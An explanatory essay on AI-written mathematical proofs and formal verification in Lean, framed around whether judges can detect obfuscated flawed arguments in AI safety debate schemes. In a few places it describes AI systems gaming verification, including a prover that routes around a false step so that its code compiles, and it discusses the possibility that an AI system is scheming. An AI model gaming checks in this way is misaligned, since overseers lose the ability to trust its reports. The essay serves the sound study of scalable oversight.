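Two optimisation specialists, Feldman and Karbasi (2025), encountered such a case in *Gödel Test*. They gave GPT-5 five new problems from their own field, which studies how to choose a set of items whose values overlap. For example, a tablet is worth less to someone who already has a computer. They meant the problems to be easy enough for a strong student to solve within a day. For each one, they supplied a short description and one or two papers, withheld their own conjecture, and checked the answer in detail.

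GPT-5's proofs for the first three problems were nearly correct. On the second, it derived a different result from the one Feldman and Karbasi had expected, and theirs was wrong. It failed on the last two, which required combining ideas from different proofs. Both failed proofs looked plausible and even convincing at first, and their deep flaws became clear only on close examination. GPT-5 had spent less than 12 minutes on each. Checking took so much work that Feldman and Karbasi limited themselves to five problems and one model.

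One special case of the fifth problem is assigning workers to jobs. Each possible worker–job pair is an item. A valid set uses each worker and each job at most once, and the aim is to find a valid set of high value. A published algorithm already handles problems with one rule of this kind. It adds one item per round, chosen at random from a promising group. To show that the result is good, the proof compares it with the unknown best set of k items. Each time the algorithm adds an item, the proof removes any conflicting items from the best set.

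A new item conflicts with at most one item in the best set when there is one rule, but can conflict with two when there are two rules. For example, if the best set has Ann baking and Bob cleaning, and the algorithm assigns Ann to cleaning, both of the best pairings must be removed. After i rounds, as few as k − 2i items may be left.

GPT-5 allowed for up to two removals per round when it described the procedure, but its calculations assumed only one, which would leave k − i items after i rounds. If k is 10, it counted seven remaining items after three rounds, when there might be only four. After five rounds there might be none, and the algorithm might have nothing more to add, but GPT-5 had it run for ten. Because of the same mistake, GPT-5 put the chance that an item in the best set is removed in the first round at no more than 10%. It can be as high as 20%, because the item can conflict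 with two of the ten items the algorithm might pick.

GPT-5 concluded from this that, in the simplest case, the algorithm achieves on average at least one-ninth of the best possible value. Nobody has disproved this bound. Feldman and Karbasi had expected the published proof to extend easily to two rules, and only realised the problem was harder after studying GPT-5's attempt. GPT-5's proof may have looked convincing partly because it confirmed what they already believed.

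They listed nine other faults in it, some trivial and some serious. In the fourth problem, GPT-5 removed a factor smaller than 1 from a lower bound, which is like arguing that a number must be at least 10 because it is at least 0.9 × 10. These proofs are poor examples of obfuscated arguments because they contain many errors, experts could find those errors, and the conclusion of the fifth may well be true. But they show that a polished argument in a familiar form can fool a specialist on first reading, at least when a 2025 model wrote it.

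### An error that was not there

A reader can also find a flaw in a sound proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model then rewrote each result in Lean. Early human auditors reported a reversed condition in one lemma.

The lemma is about games in which two players who cannot talk to each other answer separate questions, and win or lose together. If they play many games at once, how quickly does their chance of winning all of them shrink? To study this, the proof builds a set D of games, supposes that the players have won all of those, and asks how they do in the rest. The set keeps growing as long as

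average of P(lose game i | win every game in D) > δ,

where the average runs over the games outside D and δ is a small number.

The manuscript writes W for winning a game and puts a bar over it for losing. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that software dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF. A condition about losing then appeared to be about winning, and the auditors objected to it.

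A similar lemma in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) has a short proof that shows why the condition must concern losing. Suppose the players have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning every game, and a game joins the set if they would lose it more than 10% of the time when they win all the games already in the set. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning the whole set by less than 0.9. That chance can't fall below 1 in 1,000, because players who win every game also win those in the set. So at most 65 games can join, even if there are a million in total. Once no more games qualify, players who win the whole set also win each remaining game at least 90% of the time.

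Without the bar, players who never lose are a counterexample. Their average chance of winning is always 100%, so the set grows until it contains every game, and the limit on its size no longer holds. The set would stop growing only if the players were likely to lose most of the remaining games, which is the opposite of what the proof requires.

The objection was correct for the altered formula, but the manuscript had the right condition and needed no repair. The auditors withdrew their claim after looking at the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki, who took part in the audit, want the mistake kept on the record so that readers can see why the verdict changed.

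Automated checkers also raise false alarms, so someone must check the errors they report. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. The judge had faulted proofs about square numbers for omitting a case about cubes that appeared in a longer human proof but not in the theorem.

Across the ten results, Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on individual chapters and found no confirmed serious error in any main result. But the reports varied in depth and did not come from 18 independent reviewers. One of the two reports on the chapter about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry, recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to check, though it identified no error. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete",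 which is fair because a reviewer who can't follow a passage has learned little about whether it contains a mistake.

### A proof that taught its readers little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. There is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen, at least when a precisely chosen outside force acts on the fluid.

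OpenAI had heard a rumour a week earlier that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set its model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They produced around 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. Mint reported that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours.

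Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working towards a solution using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

The result was a 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect. Readers need this information to decide where to look for mistakes. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He conceded that the preliminary results he had rushed out in response were not well written either, but said their introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

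Few mathematicians think OpenAI's proof is wrong. Mathematicians' confidence in it comes mainly from the Lean version, which compiled as expected, though compiling doesn't show that the Lean version matches the written proof. Gómez-Serrano thinks the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting.

This is not an obfuscated argument, because nobody has independent grounds to doubt the conclusion. But it comes close to meeting the fourth condition, that a judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one. If an AI system had written a false proof of the same length and style, and nobody had formalised it, readers would have had few ways to tell the two apart. Nobody has tested this, however, and a specialist with reason to distrust the proof might read it much more carefully.

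### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them with one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might contain errors.

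The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had broken an argument in one of the manuscripts. Two more relied on a construction that needed this argument, so OpenAI withdrew all three. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and updating one citation. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae reported that outside experts had detected it.

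The three withdrawals are a small example of the failure Bowkis and colleagues worried about, in which several papers are wrong for the same reason. Here the connection was easy to trace because two of the papers openly built on the third. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread and that he expected people to find more.

The collection contained 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, but it relied on October reports, so it may have missed later corrections.

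The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI had withdrawn or revised by the second day make up 2.4% of the release, but this count is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages, and Xie, who surveyed 38 of the 372 families, recorded that none had gone through peer review. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

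*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. The result suggests that the number of known errors depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them, though preprints on such prominent problems may not be typical of OpenAI's output.

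Readers also don't know enough about the problems the model failed to solve, which Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish. These failures matter because a low rate of convincing mistakes can still produce many false proofs if a model attempts thousands of hard problems and its developers publish only the apparent successes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model really solved 340 of its 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing false proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 results would then be false, or roughly one in ten of those that looked solved.

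### A calculation that readers could not see

On 20 November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a flow can break down without any outside force, a question that many mathematicians consider the real Navier–Stokes problem. They used Anthropic's Claude models throughout. Buckmaster described the text as unpolished and heavily AI-assisted, and said that after their experience in September they could not risk waiting.

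Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the central calculation was still unpublished. The proof depends on a particular numerical description of a flow, and the accompanying Lean code, about 600,000 lines long, assumes that this description exists. The paper gives only the cryptographic hash of the file containing this description. Readers will be able to use the hash to confirm that the file, once released, is the one the researchers had in November, but not to check whether the calculation is right. A separate computer check designed to keep rounding errors within strict limits was also unpublished. The researchers said they would release the numerical file soon.

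As of 21 November, the claim was unconfirmed. Unlike with an obfuscated flaw, readers know which step they cannot yet check, and they could start checking it if one file were published.

### Found errors and missed ones

People or AI tools located all the confirmed errors in these cases, and found the sign error within about a day. So none of the flawed proofs meets the third condition for an obfuscated argument, that nobody can feasibly find the mistake. Most probably fail the first condition too, because the theorem may still be true when OpenAI withdraws a proof, so nobody has independent grounds to call the conclusion wrong.

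This record can't show that obfuscated proofs are rare, because a flawed proof looks like a success if nobody can find the flaw and nobody has another reason to doubt the theorem. The benchmarks for locating errors have the same limitation.

Repeated checks can miss a flaw that a better method of checking finds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three leading AI models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected, even though it was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the failed checks. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a proof and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further AI reviews approved the new version,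 but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

Stronger evidence would come from cases that start with a contradiction, such as a counterexample to a theorem with a long AI-written proof, or two manuscripts in the same release that imply opposite conclusions. Experts could then measure how long they take to find the faulty step.

Later research can test a proof's conclusion without anyone reading the proof. So far, it has supported OpenAI. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August was that Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about infinite groups, is false. Sienicki and Sienicki report that another mathematician, Zhou, independently found a counterexample, so the conjecture would remain false even if OpenAI's argument had a flaw. Zhou disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped, so this evidence is independent of OpenAI's project but not entirely independent of its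 models. A later, stronger theorem by Song would imply another of the ten results, provided that Song's proof is correct and both use the same definitions.

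## Proofs checked by computer, 2025–2026

When readers cannot tell whether a long proof is right, mathematicians can rewrite the theorem and its proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. This is called formalisation, and until recently it was very slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was only 99% sure the proof was right. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and he finished in 2014, more than eleven years after announcing the project (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*).

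AI has reduced the time needed to formalise proofs. Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the language OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that an AI system did it in 11 days.

### What the kernel checks

Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. A large program called the elaborator expands what a person or an AI system has written, shortcuts included, into a plain and much longer version called the proof term. A small, trusted program called the kernel then checks this untrusted proof term by fixed rules (Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). Nobody has to trust the author or the elaborator, because the kernel rejects the result if either makes a mistake.

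The kernel treats a statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that kind. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", the author writes a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts. If she forgets to swap them, the result has a proof of A where it should have a proof of B, and the kernel rejects the function.

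Long proofs consist of many pieces like this, and the kernel checks all of them. A judge who samples leaves from the million-leaf argument tree of 2020 will almost certainly miss the single false one, but a computer that checks every leaf will always find it. An author could not finish a formal version of that argument, because she would have to prove the false leaf.

Formal proofs are longer than the human versions. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, as Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions. The blogger suspects that it is very large for proofs in that field, and that this is why people have formalised so few of them.

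### What readers still have to trust

A proof that passes the kernel leaves four things to trust:

- The formal statement. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to decide whether that is the theorem in the title.
- The definitions. The statement uses terms such as "prime" or "smooth", and their meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code.
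- The axioms. Work based on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, normally assumes three standard axioms. An author can add others, and so assume what she ought to prove.
- The kernel, which is a program and can have bugs.

Added axioms are easy to find, since one command lists everything a theorem assumes. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also warns about the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and about commands that hand part of the checking to a larger and less trusted program. A result can also depend on an assumption that is stated openly. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, relies on an unpublished numerical profile, and the kernel can confirm only that the flow breaks down if that profile exists.

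People have found bugs in Lean's kernel. The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several kernels written independently in different programming languages. Slides from Lean (2026) list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and invite anyone to submit another, because if two kernels give different results, that reveals a bug that neither would have caught alone. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean so that people can prove things about the kernel too. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code anywhere in a proof's files could spoil the check, as cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) points out. To avoid this, a checker can export the proof as plain data and examine it with a separate program.

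A kernel can't check whether a statement and its definitions mean what their author intended. For example, mathematicians usually leave division by zero undefined, but Lean defines the result as 0. This is convenient because authors don't have to prove that a divisor is nonzero every time they write a division, and theorems that depend on this list it as a condition. But it also means that Lean accepts a proof of "There is a number x for which 1/x = 0", using x = 0, although the statement is false in ordinary mathematics.

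Suppose someone wants a formal guarantee that a safety filter fails in fewer than 1% of tests, and defines the failure rate as failures divided by tests. If nobody has tested the filter, both numbers are zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the failure rate is 0 and the guarantee can be proved.

### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1),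 and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the written proof was correct.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript with its Lean version and described two mismatches in detail. One lemma in the manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The other mismatch is in an estimate used to show that two flows must be identical. The manuscript's bound depends on one measure of how much the flows differ, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place and is proved with different inequalities.

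Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one and gives no assurance that the written one is correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's manuscript contains an error. They also accept that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct", which is the main reply to their complaint. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the manuscript is wrong. The functions in the lemma about derivatives have derivatives of every order, and the weaker bound was evidently enough, because Lean accepted the rest of the proof.

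The mismatch does matter to anyone who wants to learn from the manuscript or reuse part of it. A mathematician who cites the estimate with m + 4 derivatives relies on a claim that Lean has not checked. The mismatch also affects the search for errors. An AI system that had to follow the written argument step by step would get stuck at a false step, and readers would learn where the flaw was. A system that earns credit for any proof that compiles will work around the false step and leave the flaw in the manuscript.

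Finding a mismatch seems feasible so far. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of the two passages, it took a little over three minutes to set out the differences, but they had already pointed it to the right place. They describe comparing the two versions by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

Their strongest claim is that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". For example, a textbook might list a family of equations and, for one of them, define a number as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers. The definition makes sense only if such an n exists. No program can correctly decide whether it does for every equation in a suitable family, even with access to an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Other definitions are harder still to check, and there is no limit to how hard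 they can get.

A translator that ignores the question can produce nonsense that compiles. For example, the equation a + b = n always has a solution (a = n, b = 0), so there is no smallest n without one. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code treats this nonexistent number as 0 and proves things about it.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on the mismatches in OpenAI's proof. It rules out a translator that can always determine whether a definition makes sense. A more cautious translator could refuse to translate the passage without a proof that the number exists. It would reject some meaningful definitions but would never accept an empty one. In the terms used for debate, the theorem limits completeness and leaves soundness possible. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator must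 sometimes answer "I don't know". The same limit applies to any fixed procedure that human readers could follow.

### Proving the wrong theorem

A mistake in the formal statement is more serious, because the kernel has then checked a different theorem from the one intended. The original problem can also be badly worded, which has nothing to do with Lean. Faisal reports that many experts regard the outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as a loophole in the prize problem's wording. De Moura said that members of the Lean community had checked the proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. Those checks settle whether the theorem follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to decide whether it answers the question they meant to ask. They can do so by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

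Mistakes in translating the statement into Lean are common, at least among AI systems from early 2026. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle, an automated prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Lean accepted complete proofs from Aristotle for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. So at least 249 of its roughly 803 accepted proofs proved a different statement from the one in the textbook. For example, one problem asks for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but not that it is the only one.

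General-purpose models varied widely on the same problems. GPT-5.4 stated 85.2% of them correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.8%. A system that combined several models reached 97.4%, but the post advertises that system, which is the author's own product, so the figures need independent confirmation.

A larger project had more serious problems. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified items. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find any that were accurate. Another found that the algebraic geometry Meta had proved was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems. The users'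 reports are based on quick readings of a few books by individual experts, not a systematic audit, but the experts found the faults easily.

Experts can reread the one short statement of a prize problem as often as they like, but a textbook has thousands of statements, each resting on definitions that may be wrong. A mistake in an early definition spoils everything that uses it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

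The largest test of all this began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes paper the same day. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The function's behaviour is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

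He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no proof that people could read. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

A day later, a joint statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed full confidence in the proof. It answers four questions that Buzzard had set out on 12 November for any claim that someone has checked a proof in Lean:

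1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already part of Mathlib, so Alpöge did not write it, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical exported proofs.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The community wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the same.
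4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. A checker written in Rust took just under 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three minutes. Another checker hit a limit on computing steps in five of the files but passed them when he raised the limit. He found that the proof assumes only the three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

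All these checkers use the same formal statement, so their agreement is no evidence that the statement, or the definitions behind it, are right. The evidence for that comes from elsewhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal statement more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. The same project used the definitions to prove an established theorem about primes, which would probably have failed if they were wrong. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

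The statement fits on one line and avoids a problem with default values. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there, so the definition excludes that point.

Sutherland's checks also cover a more general version of the hypothesis, about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that the broadest form of the conjecture covers many functions beyond these.

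Mathematicians do not understand why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge has said that parts of the argument use techniques outside his field that he does not fully understand. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The article also reported that he had been joking when he said a readable version would take 250,000 pages. He expects that much of the code will prove unnecessary. Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation of the methods, but by late November there was still no conventional written proof.

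The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute expects the path to human understanding to be arduous and has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

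The case for the theorem is therefore about as strong as a computer check can make it, and much stronger than the case for any AI-written proof that people have only read. An argument of this size in ordinary prose could easily have contained a flaw that nobody could find, but the checkers took only half an hour to check the Lean version.

### Reading only a few bits

The kernel has to process the whole proof. In the early 1990s, complexity theorists discovered that a reader can check a proof by reading far less. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites these results as background. Someone with a formal proof can re-encode it as a somewhat longer string of bits, called a probabilistically checkable proof. The reader picks a few positions at random, reads only those bits, and applies a simple test. A correct proof always passes. If the theorem has no proof of the stated length,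 any string fails at least half the time. In 20 independent repetitions, a false claim passes every test with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

This works because the encoding spreads any error over almost the entire string. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and a computer can calculate a number for each one that is 0 if the step is right and something else if it is wrong. Call these numbers e₁ to e₁₀₀₀ and combine them:

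E(x) = e₁ + e₂x + e₃x² + … + e₁₀₀₀x⁹⁹⁹

If every step is right, E(x) is 0 for every x. If even one step is wrong, E(x) can be 0 for at most 999 values of x, because a polynomial has no more zeros than its highest power. Picking x at random from a million values will then give a nonzero answer more than 99.9% of the time, whereas reading one step at random would find the error only 0.1% of the time. Most of the rest of the real construction checks that the author's table really contains such values, again by reading only a few entries.

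The method needs a complete formal proof because a fixed rule must be able to calculate a number for every step. No such rule can assign a number to "It is easy to see that" or to a claim that an expert would have to judge, and an author can't encode steps she has not written out. The method therefore can't solve the problem in the physics debates of 2020, where the claims were in ordinary language and nobody could expand all of them.

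A failed test also does not show where the error is. The reader learns that the proof is wrong, as the honest debater did in the physics debates. Here, however, the judge can confirm that it is wrong without anyone finding the flaw.

### One prover instead of two debaters

Interactive proofs use the same kind of algebra in a conversation where a weak verifier questions one powerful prover, with no second debater to look for mistakes. In the counting game from the debate experiments, a prover might overstate the total for a long range by 8, then give a figure for each half, with the whole excess in the second. A verifier who simply picks a half at random misses the error half the time, and one who does this for 20 splits almost always misses it.

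If the quantities come from a suitable formula, the verifier can use a method called the sum-check protocol. He treats the prover's two figures as the values of a straight line at positions 0 and 1. Instead of choosing one of the figures, he picks one of a million positions at random and asks her to defend her line's value there. Her line and the true line meet only at position 0, so he misses the error only one time in a million. She splits that value into two new figures, and he repeats the process. After 20 rounds, the chance that he has missed the error is at most 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. If he hasn't missed it, he can expose it by working out the formula once.

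The formula has to be defined at positions such as 372,914 as well as at 0 and 1. A person can judge whether the first or the second of two medical studies is flawed, but no study corresponds to position 372,914. This algebra therefore doesn't work for human judgement, and a scheme that relies on human judgement needs another way to check a person's answers.

Some answers are easy for a single model to prove. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it can point out that 6 divides both, and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues trained models to prove their own answers to a verifier, using greatest common divisors as a test case.

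*How to Avoid Debate*, the July 2026 proposal for a single prover, aims to extend such methods to tasks that include human judgements. It would remove the risk that a clever opponent misleads the judge, or that two copies of one model overlook the same mistake. But, as in doubly-efficient debate, someone must first write the task as precise instructions, which an expert who relies on trained intuition can't do.

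### What formalisation removes

Complete formalisation removes two of the four conditions for an obfuscated argument. Someone can locate a flawed step, because the kernel stops there, and the judge can tell a flawed proof from a sound one, because only the sound one passes. It no longer matters that few steps are flawed. If a counterexample to a formally checked theorem appeared, people would need to search only the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the kernel, however long the proof was.

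Computer checking does not help with sound arguments that nobody has managed to formalise, and a judge who accepted only formal proofs would reject them all. A formally checked proof can also rest on flawed definitions. This is unlikely for the Riemann Hypothesis, because its statement is one line long and mathematicians have used its terms for over a century. The risk would be greater for a formal statement that an AI system is not scheming. Nobody has defined scheming in terms of a network's weights, and a definition with thousands of conditions could hide a mistake as well as any argument could.

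Some results that bear on AI safety can be stated formally. The compact proofs about small networks, for example, guarantee accuracy on a known set of inputs. Irving (2023) announced the Lean version of the theorem on doubly-efficient debate in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, describing the theorem as "fairly simple" and the paper as a baby step. The formal statement gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. These are probabilities of success, and Irving explained that they only need to exceed one half. The theorem treats the human judge as a source of answers, so it can't establish whether those answers are good.

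Most claims about the safety of a particular AI system depend on evidence about how people behave, what a model encountered in training, or whether an experiment on a weak system carries over to a strong one. Such claims do not follow from axioms. Lean could check the calculation in which ten favourable papers left a 9% chance that a system was scheming, but not the most important figure in it, the 10% chance that the theory behind all ten papers was wrong.
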